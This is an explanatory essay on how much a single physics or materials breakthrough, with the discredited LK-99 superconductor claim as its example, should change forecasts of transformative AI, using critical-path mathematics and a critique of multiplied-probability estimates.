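# Should one physics or materials breakthrough change forecasts of when transformative AI arrives?

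## The claim and the superconductor report that raised it

LK-99 is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a team based in South Korea announced that it was a room-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance at everyday temperature and pressure. Nobody had found such a material before, and nobody has since. The claim was discredited within weeks, but before then it led some people to wonder how much a discovery of that size should change forecasts of when AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy. One answer is that the date should hardly move, because such AI still requires many other advances. Another is that a single result can bring the date forward by years if it removes the right obstacle.

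### What the Korean team reported, and how it fell

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, and engineers now use it in the magnets of hospital scanners and particle accelerators. But known superconductors need either deep cold or enormous pressure. One compound of hydrogen and sulfur superconducts at 203 kelvin (−70 °C), but only at 155 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure.

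Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism*, claimed to have avoided both requirements. Their paper was one of two preprints posted online on 22 July, before peer review. It put the critical temperature of LK-99, below which resistance vanishes, above 400 kelvin (127 °C) at ordinary pressure. The team had measured a sharp change in resistivity near 104.8 °C. They had also filmed a small piece of the material rising partway off a magnet, which they attributed to the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor expels magnetic fields. One sample responded to a magnetic field about 5,450 times as strongly as graphite does, but another responded only about 23 times as strongly. They proposed that copper atoms replace some of the lead, shrinking the crystal by 0.48 percent, and that the resulting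 strain makes it superconduct.

The recipe was to heat lead oxide and lead sulfate at 725 °C for a day, heat copper and phosphorus at 550 °C for two days, then grind the products together and bake them at 925 °C for five to twenty hours. This was simple enough that dozens of laboratories tried it immediately.

Within days, Silicon Valley executives were posting about the material, as Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Scientists are skeptical of mysterious supposedly superconductive material*. Part of the excitement was about AI. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Was Silicon Valley So Obsessed with LK-99 Superconductor Claims?*, noted that the industry was spending billions on new chips and on the energy to train AI models with them. A wire without resistance wastes no energy as heat, so people hoped for computers that do more work per unit of electricity. Sam Stanwyck, a physicist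 at the chipmaker Nvidia, was more cautious in The Decoder's *What LK-99 could have meant for HPC, quantum and AI*. He said that most of the power a modern computer uses goes to moving data between operations, so the connections inside supercomputers would probably benefit first. He expected more efficient machines, and perhaps more of them, but no sudden jump in the computing power available for AI.

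The first replications were discouraging but not decisive. Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, followed the Korean heat treatment at India's National Physical Laboratory and found no sign of bulk superconductivity. *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* (Harris, 2023) describes another early sample from Beihang University in Beijing that behaved like a semiconductor. Theoretical work was briefly more encouraging. Groups in Shenyang and at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California calculated that the proposed crystal would have "flat bands", an electronic feature that sometimes accompanies superconductivity, and the material's supporters on social media were thrilled.

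*How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (Garisto, 2023) describes how researchers refuted the claim by finding ordinary explanations for each of the striking observations. On 7 August, a team at Peking University reported that its own samples half-levitated because they were ferromagnetic, like iron filings. The magnet tilted the pellet onto one end but could not lift it clear. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which the resistivity dropped, 104.8 °C, because copper sulfide changes structure at almost exactly that point and its resistivity falls steeply below it. The Korean recipe leaves behind a good deal of copper and sulfur. On 8 August, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described one sample with 5 percent copper sulfide and another with 70 percent. Only the second showed the sharp drop in resistivity.

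On 14 August, 23 days after the preprints, a group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart reported growing pure crystals of LK-99 without sulfur. The crystals were transparent, purple and insulating, with a resistance in the millions of ohms.

Much of this work was hurried, and a defender could still suppose that some rare grain in the original Korean samples was superconducting. That November, a slower study, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), examined samples made with the original recipe and reached the same conclusion, again tracing the anomalies to copper sulfide. The forecasting site Metaculus had asked its users *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery...* (2023), and resolved the question as "No" in January 2025.

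### What people said about AI while the claim was alive

On 1 August 2023, while the matter was still open, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published *My current LK99 questions* on the forum LessWrong. To help judge whether LK-99 was really a superconductor, he asked what else could produce the team's graph of current against voltage, and how surprising the flat-band calculation would be if LK-99 were an ordinary material. AI came up only in the comments, where readers suggested several ways a real superconductor might change when transformative AI arrives.

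The most elaborate of these involved brain scanners. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps brain activity, and the machines are huge and expensive partly because their superconducting magnets need constant cooling. One reader imagined that magnets that needed no cooling would allow a scanner the size of a helmet, and eventually one in every smartphone. This reader wanted the scanners for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and pictured hundreds of researchers recording their own brains in the hours before an insight. But another reader argued that companies could train AI models on recordings from cheap scanners, and that this alone would bring forward artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). A sceptic answered that anyone who wants fMRI data can already get plenty, and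 doubted that ten or a hundred times as much would matter. The first reader replied that the increase would be more like ten thousand to a hundred thousand times. Someone else doubted that fMRI could pick out the mental events in question.

One commenter suggested that LK-99 would delay AI if it set off a boom of its own, because investors who now have few good alternatives to AI would gain one, and some of the capital and talent going into AI would go elsewhere. Another thought the breakthrough would instead attract more money to AI, because making AI a little cheaper to build, and robots better, would raise the return on investing in it. The same commenter suspected that people might need advanced AI before they could get much out of the superconductor, since making it cheaply would require better robots and searching for new kinds of circuit would require a lot of computing.

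These were quick remarks on a forum. Nobody estimated how many years a superconductor would shift AI's arrival, and the commenters disagreed on whether it would come sooner or later. The remarks are still useful because they explain how a new material could affect that date, which most of the public excitement did not. All of the proposed effects are indirect. Commenters argued that a superconductor would change the supply of data, the flow of investment, or the cost of hardware, but nobody argued that AI would be impossible without one.

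### What a forecast of AI consists of

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, unlike AGI, which is defined by its abilities. A system could match people at every intellectual task and not yet be transformative if factories, hospitals and offices had barely begun to use it.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is best expressed as a probability for each year, because a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. Two common summaries are the expected date, which is the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities, and the median, which is the date by which that level of AI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

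Whether a discovery changes a forecast much can depend on whether the forecast is summarized by its expected date or its median. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2030, 30 percent in 2040 and 30 percent in 2080. The expected date is 0.4 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2040 + 0.3 × 2080 = 2048. The median is 2040, because the cumulative probability passes 50 percent there. If a discovery then persuades this person to shift 10 percentage points from 2080 to 2040, the expected date falls to 2044 but the median stays at 2040.

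Real forecasts often have a long tail of late dates that strongly affects the average. Metaculus has shown a forecast from 67 people for room-temperature superconductivity, with a central date of September 2052 and a range from October 2035 to after 2080. Nobody can calculate an expected date from those figures, because "after 2080" might mean 2090 or 2500. If a forecaster thinks the event may never happen, the expected date doesn't exist, though there may still be a median.

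An update is a change that a forecaster makes because of new information. A discovery can justify an update in two ways. It can speed up AI development by giving engineers something they lacked. Or the forecaster can learn something about the world from it, for instance that research is moving faster than they had assumed, even if the discovery has no use in AI. The argument below is about the first way.

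It also depends on how AI gets built. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a company runs text, images or other data through thousands of specialised chips, which make predictions and adjust the numbers to improve later predictions. The amount of computation depends on how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they run, and both the chips and their cooling need electricity. Algorithms, the methods of training and running the model, determine how capable a model can be with a given amount of computation. Researchers use the term effective compute for the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company with three times the computation and algorithms twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Data provides the examples from which the model learns. These inputs can substitute for one another to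 some extent, but a severe shortage of any one limits the use of the rest. A hall full of chips, for example, can't run without a connection to the grid. A superconductor would mostly affect chips and electricity. It would not directly improve algorithms, and would affect data only through an indirect route such as the brain scanners.

### The argument in five premises

The case for leaving the date more or less alone goes as follows.

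1. Many advances are still required. A required step is one without which no route leads to transformative AI, and several such steps remain. They might include better algorithms, more electricity, or machines that can act reliably in the physical world.
2. The date is set by when the last of them is in place. Having most of the steps early is no help while one is missing.
3. Their arrival times are largely independent. A forecaster who learns that one step came early has learned little about when the others will come.
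4. A physics result supplies at most one of them. A superconductor might improve hardware, but it would not also deliver the missing algorithm. It might supply none of the steps, if AI can manage without it.
5. It takes years to become usable. Stanwyck made this point about LK-99 in The Decoder, with graphene as his example of a promising material that took decades to have a commercial impact.

The conclusion is that the expected date moves little.

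Suppose that ten required steps remained in July 2023, that an efficient new conductor was one of them, and that LK-99 had been real. Nine steps would have been left. If one of those nine was going to finish last anyway, transformative AI would arrive on the same date as before. The discovery would bring that date forward only if the conductor would otherwise have finished last, and then only to the date when the next-slowest step was complete. Time spent turning the material into working hardware would reduce the gain further. Averaged over all possible futures, the gain is small. This would be true even if LK-99 had led to the rebuilding of the world's power grids.

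The opposing view accepts the second premise but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI is waiting on one missing piece, the discovery of that piece determines when AI arrives. The number of other steps doesn't matter if they will all be ready in time. A long delay between discovery and use doesn't necessarily make the discovery date less important either. If AI needs a material that will take ten years to reach the factory whenever it is found, finding it eight years sooner brings AI eight years sooner, as long as the material is still the last piece to arrive. Someone who believed in late July 2023 that AI was waiting for this kind of hardware had good reason to make a large change to their forecast, in proportion to the chance that LK-99 was real.

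## How the date depends on many required steps

How much one early step should change the forecast depends largely on whether people can work on all the required steps at once or must finish each before starting the next, and on whether some other route avoids those steps.

### Steps with known dates

Suppose transformative AI requires four steps that are under way at the same time, and three of them will finish in 2030, 2034 and 2040. AI arrives when the last of the four finishes. If a discovery moves the fourth step from 2036 to 2026, AI still arrives in 2040. If a discovery moves the fourth step from 2045 to 2035, AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2045. The fourth step finishes ten years sooner, but AI arrives only five years sooner because the step due in 2040 now finishes last.

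Transformative AI arrives at max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄), where each T is the date one required step finishes. The case for leaving forecasts unchanged after a single breakthrough relies on the last step to finish setting the arrival date.

When steps must happen in sequence, their durations add up. Engineers might have to find a new conductor, then learn to make wires from it, then design chips, and then build a factory. If each stage takes five years, the whole process takes 20. A discovery that cuts any one stage to two years saves three years overall. It would still save three years if there were forty stages, though that would be a smaller share of the total.

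So even if many advances are still required, one of them barely matters only if most of the steps are also running in parallel. The argument's third premise, that the arrival times are largely independent, rules out a strict sequence, because in a sequence every early arrival brings the next one forward. But readers can easily accept that premise without noticing how much the conclusion depends on it.

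Some AI forecasts add up the time needed for separate steps. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and added time for each gap between the test and the real job. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* also split the forecast into categories, estimated each separately and added them up. In a forecast like this, a result that immediately closed one gap would save all the time allotted to it. If engineers can work on several gaps at once, adding up the times overstates both the total wait and the time saved by closing any one gap. The team behind AI 2027 has since moved to a unified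 model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

When routes to transformative AI are alternatives rather than required steps, the arrival date is set by the first route to be completed. Suppose a route using ordinary silicon chips would be complete in 2042 and one using superconducting chips in 2050. AI would then arrive in 2042. A discovery that brings the superconducting route forward by six years, to 2044, would not change that date, but one that brings it forward by fourteen years, to 2036, would make AI arrive six years sooner. An advance on the slower route therefore changes the forecast only if it is large enough to make that route finish first.

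### Steps with uncertain dates

Nobody knows the dates, so we have to compare averages. A convenient assumption is that the time each step takes is exponentially distributed, which means an unfinished step has the same chance of being completed in the coming year however long people have worked on it. With a mean of 10 years, that chance is about 9.5 percent a year. The assumption suits a discovery that could come at any time, but it fits construction badly because a project becomes more likely to finish within a year as work progresses.

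Take ten independent steps of this kind, all under way at once. While all ten are unfinished, completions come ten times as often as they would for a single step, so the average wait for the first completion is 10/10 = 1 year. Nine steps remain, and the average wait for the next completion is 10/9 years. The waits go on lengthening until one step is left, which takes another 10 years on average. The total is

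10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10) = 29.3 years.

If a discovery immediately completes one of the ten steps, the same sum for the remaining nine stops at 1/9 and comes to 28.3 years, so the discovery saves one year. That step had a one in ten chance of finishing last, in which case it would have held everything up by an average of ten years after the others were done, so its expected delay was one year. The median moves by about the same amount, from 27.0 years to 26.0.

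With only two such steps, the expected wait is 10 × (1 + 1/2) = 15 years. Completing one of them shortens the expected wait by five years, to 10.

Some steps may take much longer than others. Suppose that nine steps have a mean of 2 years and one has a mean of 20. The nine short steps take 2 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/9) = 5.7 years on average to finish. We then add the average extra time for the long step, which requires the chance that it is still unfinished at that point. At the start, the short steps finish at a combined rate of 9/2 = 4.5 a year and the long one at a rate of 1/20 = 0.05 a year, so the chance that a short step finishes first is 4.5/4.55. With eight short steps left, the chance is 4/4.05. Continuing down to the last short step and multiplying the nine fractions gives a 0.76 chance that the long step outlasts all the short ones. If it does, it takes 20 more years on average, which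 adds 0.76 × 20 = 15.2 years. The expected wait is 20.8 years.

Completing one of the short steps at the outset shortens the wait by 0.054 years, or about 20 days. Completing the long step instead leaves only the nine short ones and a wait of 5.7 years.

| Steps under way at once | Step completed by the discovery | Expected wait before | Expected wait after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with mean 10 years | Any one | 29.3 years | 28.3 years | 1 year |
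| Two with mean 10 years | Either one | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Nine with mean 2 years, one with mean 20 | A short one | 20.8 years | 20.8 years | 20 days |
| Nine with mean 2 years, one with mean 20 | The long one | 20.8 years | 5.7 years | 15.2 years |

The last two rows have the same number of steps and the same expected wait before the discovery, yet the savings differ by a factor of nearly 300. A forecaster can learn little from counting the remaining steps without some idea of how long each will take.

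The time saved also depends on the shape of the probability distribution for each step. Suppose that each of the ten equal steps is certain to finish within 20 years and is equally likely to finish at any point in that period. The mean is still 10 years. On average, ten such dates divide the 20 years into eleven equal gaps, so the last step finishes after 20 × 10/11 = 18.2 years. With nine steps, it finishes after 20 × 9/10 = 18.0 years. The discovery saves 66 days instead of a year. Under the exponential distribution, each step has a small chance of taking several decades, and most of the time a discovery saves comes from removing that chance.

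Rival routes further reduce the value of a discovery. Suppose AI can arrive by either of two routes, each needing two parallel steps with a mean of 10 years. The average wait is the area under the curve of the probability that AI has not arrived by time t. Write x for the chance that a single step is unfinished after t years, so that x = e^(−t/10) and the area under xⁿ is 10/n. A route is unfinished with probability 1 − (1 − x)² = 2x − x², and both routes are unfinished with probability (2x − x²)² = 4x² − 4x³ + x⁴. The average wait is therefore 10 × (4/2 − 4/3 + 1/4) = 9.2 years. If a discovery supplies one step on one route, the probability that both routes are unfinished becomes x(2x − x²) = 2x² − x³, and the average wait falls to 10 × (2/2 − 1/3) = 6.7 years. The discovery shortens the average wait by 2.5 years, half as much as it would if there were only one route.

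### The critical path

Planners of large projects have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method. At about the same time, the US Navy developed a similar method, the program evaluation and review technique (PERT), for its Polaris missile. Both methods start with a list of steps, an estimate of how long each will take, and which steps must finish before others can start. The planner works forward through the list, starting each step when the last of its predecessors finishes, so the calculation needs only maxima and sums. The chain of dependent steps that takes longest, called the critical path, sets the finishing date.

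The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) gives the example of finishing the inside of a house. Builders lay the floors in six days. They then install the kitchen cabinets in two days, while others install the laundry cabinets in one. After both sets of cabinets are in, they fit the plumbing in three days. The critical path runs through the floors, the kitchen cabinets and the plumbing, and takes 11 days. The laundry cabinets have one day of float, meaning that they can be finished a day late without delaying the house.

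Float measures how late a step can be without delaying the project. Critical path drag is more useful for judging a discovery. The project management writer Stephen Devaux uses the term for the time that a critical step adds to the whole project. When each step waits for its predecessors to finish, a critical step's drag is its own duration or the smallest float among the steps running alongside it, whichever is less. The kitchen cabinets take two days but have a drag of only one, because without them the plumbers would still have to wait a day for the laundry. The floors have nothing running alongside them, so their drag is the full six days. In the earlier example with known dates, the step due in 2036 had four years of float and no drag. The step due in 2045 had five years of drag, so a discovery about that step alone could have saved at most five years.

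PERT also allows for uncertain durations. The planner collects an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate for each step, and takes a weighted average in which the most likely figure counts four times. Estimates of 4, 6 and 10 days give (4 + 24 + 10)/6 = 6.3 days. But a planner who puts these averages into the network to calculate the finishing date will usually get one that is too early. With ten equal steps, this procedure would give 10 years, when the true expected wait is 29.3 years.

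GAO calls this error merge bias. If two parallel tests each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36 percent. With a third such test, the chance that all three do is 22 percent. One milestone in a Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule had 57 paths leading into it. Even if each path independently had a 99 percent chance of being on time, the milestone would have had only a 56 percent chance.

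Calculating the full range of finishing dates exactly is rarely practical. In *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization*, Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues (2021) note that computing the chance of missing a deadline is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method, even when the steps are independent and each can take only one of two durations. Planners therefore use simulations, in which a computer draws a random duration for every step, finds the critical path, and repeats this thousands of times. A step's criticality index is the share of runs in which it lies on the critical path.

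For parallel steps, the indices add up to 100 percent, so each of the ten equal steps has an index of 10 percent. In the uneven case, the long step has an index of 76 percent and each short one 2.7 percent. When steps follow one another, several can be critical in the same run, so the total can exceed 100 percent. GAO's simulation of building a whole house produced indices between 36 and 60 percent for selected steps. GAO also warns that a step can have a high index only because it shares a path with a riskier step.

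The estimates that go into such a simulation can be wrong. In 2009, GAO used the method on a Las Vegas hospital that was due in August 2011, and put the median date at March 2012. The government accepted the building in December 2011, about four months late but earlier than at least 90 percent of the simulated dates.

Whole brain emulation, one route to human-level machine intelligence, would mean scanning a human brain in great detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, provides something close to a criticality index for this route. He dated emulation to the arrival of the last of three requirements: cheap enough computing power, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. He generated 100,000 possible futures, partly from past trends and partly from his own guesses. Hardware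 arrived last in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When he used a different historical record of computing costs, hardware's share fell to 32 percent and neuroscience's rose to 51 percent. A forecaster's estimate of how much a new computing material matters would therefore depend heavily on which record they used.

Construction data give some support to the idea that most steps in a large project have little effect on when it finishes. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) examined 323 schedules from 77 building projects, with between 100 and 16,000 steps each. The share of steps on the critical path fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −0.79. At that rate, the share would be nearly 40 times smaller in a schedule with 10,000 steps than in one with 100. If AI development is at all similar,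 a step picked at random is unlikely to be critical.

But Vazquez and colleagues also found that the length of the critical path didn't predict how widely delays spread, because delays also cascade from steps that lie off it. A non-critical step can hold up the whole project if it runs late enough, which is a reason to distrust confident opinions about which step will finish last. An early discovery that completes a non-critical step still gives no reason to forecast transformative AI sooner, because it doesn't shorten the critical path.

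### What a year saved on one step is worth

A step's criticality index, the probability that the step is critical, determines how much a small time saving on it is worth. If the same step takes one month less in each of a thousand simulated futures, the project finishes a month earlier in the futures where that step is critical and no earlier in the others. The average gain is therefore one month multiplied by the criticality index. With ten equal steps, saving a month on one of them brings the expected date forward by about three days.

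Krivulin (1993), in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures*, supplies the mathematics behind this. He writes the finishing time of a network using only sums, maxima and minima, and proves that, under fairly mild conditions, averaging the effect of a small change over simulated runs gives the right answer for the expected finishing time. The conditions include independent, continuously varying durations, which make exact ties between paths vanishingly unlikely. In each run, only the predecessor that finishes last passes its change on to the next step. One of his examples has six steps, with durations τ₁ to τ₆ and a finishing time of

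τ₁ + max{max{τ₂, τ₃} + τ₄, τ₃ + τ₅} + τ₆.

Steps 1 and 6 are outside the maxima, so saving a year on either always shortens the total time by a year. Saving a year on step 2 shortens the total only if step 2 takes longer than step 3 and the branch through step 4 takes longer than the one through step 5.

For parallel steps, a large saving on one step brings the date forward by less than the index suggests, because once that step is early enough, another finishes last and further savings have no effect. With ten equal steps, the chosen step finishes last with probability 1/10, and when it does, it trails the last of the others by an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 years. In that case, saving s years on it brings the date forward by s years or the whole lag, whichever is smaller. Averaged over all cases, including those where another step finishes last, the gain is 1 − e^(−s/10)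 years.

| Time saved on the step in every future | Gain if the 10 percent rate held throughout | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 years | 0.095 years |
| 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.39 years |
| 10 years | 1 year | 0.63 years |
| 20 years | 2 years | 0.86 years |

However large the saving, the gain never exceeds one year, which is what the forecaster would get if the step were complete today.

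The rule assumes that a discovery saves the same amount of time in every future, but many discoveries would instead speed up the work by some percentage. This saves the most time in the futures where the step takes longest, which are also the futures where it is most likely to finish last. Cutting one step's mean from 10 years to 9 brings the expected date forward by 0.27 years, nearly three times as much as taking a flat year off it. The most that can be gained from the step is still the same, because cutting its mean from 9 years to nothing brings the date forward by only another 0.73 years.

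### When the same discovery is worth more

If the steps' completion times are exponentially distributed, completing one of k unfinished steps saves 10/k years. A discovery therefore saves one year when ten steps are unfinished, two years when five are, and ten years when it is the last step left. The same discovery, equally difficult to make, saves more time later because other steps have been completed in the meantime.

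Two people can therefore agree on all the mathematics and still disagree widely about how much LK-99 should change their forecasts, if one thinks transformative AI still needs many steps and the other thinks it needs only one.

In this model, the waits between completions get longer as the steps run out. Of the expected 29.3 years, the last step takes 10 on average and the one before it takes 5, so just over half of the expected wait passes with only one or two steps missing. A forecaster who checked at a random moment would quite often find that a single discovery would bring the expected date forward by five years or more.

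In Sandberg's simulations, when neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, computers had sometimes become far more powerful than emulation required. He points out that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after a long period in which outsiders believed the field was getting nowhere. An outside observer would therefore see little progress just before the one result that mattered most.

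### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these examples assume that every step will arrive eventually. In 20 percent of Sandberg's futures, emulation never came because computers never became good enough, and with the other record of computing costs the figure was 51 percent. In Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Sandberg's assumption that the cost of computing would soon reach a floor and never fall below it. If there is such a floor, a new material that broke through it would raise the probability that the milestone is ever reached. That effect can't be measured in years saved, because there was no date to bring forward.

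The examples also assume that effort can't change how long each step takes. In practice, when one step is finished, the people and money devoted to it can move to the others and speed them up, so an early discovery is worth more than the model implies. The steps may also depend on one another. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite evidence that the durations of steps in real projects tend to be correlated when the steps share resources or when the same setback affects all of them.

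The hardest omissions to fix in a forecast are the steps that nobody has listed. Researchers don't know all the steps that transformative AI requires, and past attempts to list them have gone badly. *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method of adding up gaps because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so they find new gaps once AI has closed the known ones. Chess is the standard example. Some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but computers beat the world champion while remaining useless at almost everything else.

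Overlooking required steps can badly distort a forecaster's estimate of a discovery's value. Suppose a forecaster lists two parallel steps, each with a mean of 10 years, and a discovery completes one of them. The forecaster cuts the expected wait from 15 years to 10. If there were eight more such steps that nobody had thought of, the discovery actually cut the expected wait only from 29.3 years to 28.3. The forecaster has overstated the discovery's value by a factor of five and still expects AI 18 years too soon. If the steps had to be completed in sequence, the missing ones would make the forecast even more premature, but the discovery would shorten the expected wait by the full ten years.

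## Whether the steps are required and independent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten steps that they thought were necessary, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4 percent. Most of the arguments about whether the steps toward transformative AI are required and independent came up in the dispute over that number.

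### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took that to mean $25 an hour, including training and any robot body, with enough machines at work to matter to the world economy. This standard is harder to meet than the one for transformative AI, which could arrive while people still held many jobs.

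| Step | Probability by 2043 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay that AI itself causes or advises | 90% | 95% |
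| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

Each figure assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

Some of the reasoning behind the 60 percent estimate for algorithms is out of date. The estimate rested partly on jobs that AI had failed to take over after years of investment, most prominently driving. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

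The 40 percent estimate for fast learning has held up less well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that people need 20 to 30 years of sequential practice to master a skilled job, and that an AI learning the same way would miss the deadline. But companies train language models in months, on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and can copy what one model learns to as many machines as they like. The worry makes more sense for physical skills. An AI chef that changes its recipe after every soufflé has to bake them one at a time, so it can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can.

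Part of the cost step is no longer required either. The essay estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that renting that much computation in 2023 would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. But GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote text far more cheaply than a person on $25 an hour. Some valuable work clearly needs much less computation than the essay estimates the brain uses, though this doesn't show that AI could do every job at that price.

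Robots, chip factories and power plants are still uncertain, and so are the five possible derailments, since a war or a depression could happen at any time before 2043.

### What a hardware discovery would add

Suppose a discovery in 2023 had made the cost step certain. The other nine probabilities multiply to 2.5 percent, so the total would have risen from 0.4 percent to 2.5 percent. That is a sixfold increase, but only two percentage points. Someone whose plans assumed that AGI of this kind wouldn't arrive by 2043 would have had little reason to change them.

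A real discovery would probably have done less than that, because running costs depend on software as well as hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the computation that an AGI might need into ten equally likely bands, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less to 10²⁵ or more. They gave chips a 2 percent chance of no improvement in cost-effectiveness, a 50 percent chance of about a tenfold improvement, 40 percent for a hundredfold, 6 percent for a thousandfold, and 2 percent for ten-thousandfold or better. Of the 50 possible combinations, those with running costs of about $3 an hour or less, which leaves room in the $25 for training and robots, have probabilities that add up to the essay's 16 percent.

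If a new material had guaranteed chips 10,000 times as cost-effective, four of the ten bands would have met that standard, raising the cost step to 40 percent and the total to 1.0 percent. The most demanding band would require chips to improve by a factor of at least ten billion.

Better chips would also reduce the number of factories and power plants that AI needs. If the same material had also made the chips-and-electricity step certain, the total would have reached 2.2 percent. So the argument's fourth premise, that a physics result supplies at most one step, is a little too strict, because one material can help with several steps even if it completes none of them.

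Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect such a discovery. Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate. They gave a 20 percent chance that someone would invent a better device by about 2035, a 5 percent chance that it would then be more than ten times better, and a 30 percent chance that industry could produce it at scale in time. Multiplied together, these estimates give a 0.3 percent chance that all three would happen.

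### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small one. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of success, multiplying gives an 11 percent chance that all ten succeed. Each step would need a 93 percent chance to bring the total to about 50 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75 percent.

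The blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong:

1. Forecasters estimate each stage as it looks today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded. Even those who try to do this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
2. They overlook other routes, so they treat stages as required when some of them are optional.
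3. People prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic will be tempted to list more.

A numerical example shows the first error. Suppose AI needs five steps, and each has a 90 percent chance if investors keep paying for AI and a 10 percent chance if they stop. If those two futures are equally likely, each step has a 50 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the five together gives 3 percent. But success at the first step is strong evidence that investors are still paying, so the chance of the second step rises to 82 percent. With each further success, the chance of the next step rises again, to 89 percent for the third and about 90 percent for the last two. The correct product is therefore about 30 percent.

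Kaufman had estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each stage's probability on the earlier stages, and that the main alternative route he knew of had less than a 0.1 percent chance of working. He admitted that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened, and that his first version had so many categories for unlisted problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure.

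He still thinks the method is good, because it makes people consider each step. Businesses often use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, sign up and buy something. But a business can measure each of those rates on thousands of customers. Nobody has a record of previous transformative AIs to measure, so the comparison supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports the probabilities themselves.

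The probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A, however closely the two are related. Kaufman and others who defend the method are therefore right that it doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that A and B are both required and that the forecaster can estimate the probability of B given A.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argued that they had avoided it. Their estimate for chips and electricity assumes a world that builds factories and power stations far faster than today's, and their estimates for war and regulation assume governments alarmed by how close AGI is. They described most steps generally enough to cover many kinds of AI, and their only firm assumption about a specific technology was that AGI by 2043 would run on transistors. They also pointed out that the same method gives a 41 percent probability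 by 2100. That is a fair reply to the objection that the method can only produce tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that they got the conditions right for 2043.

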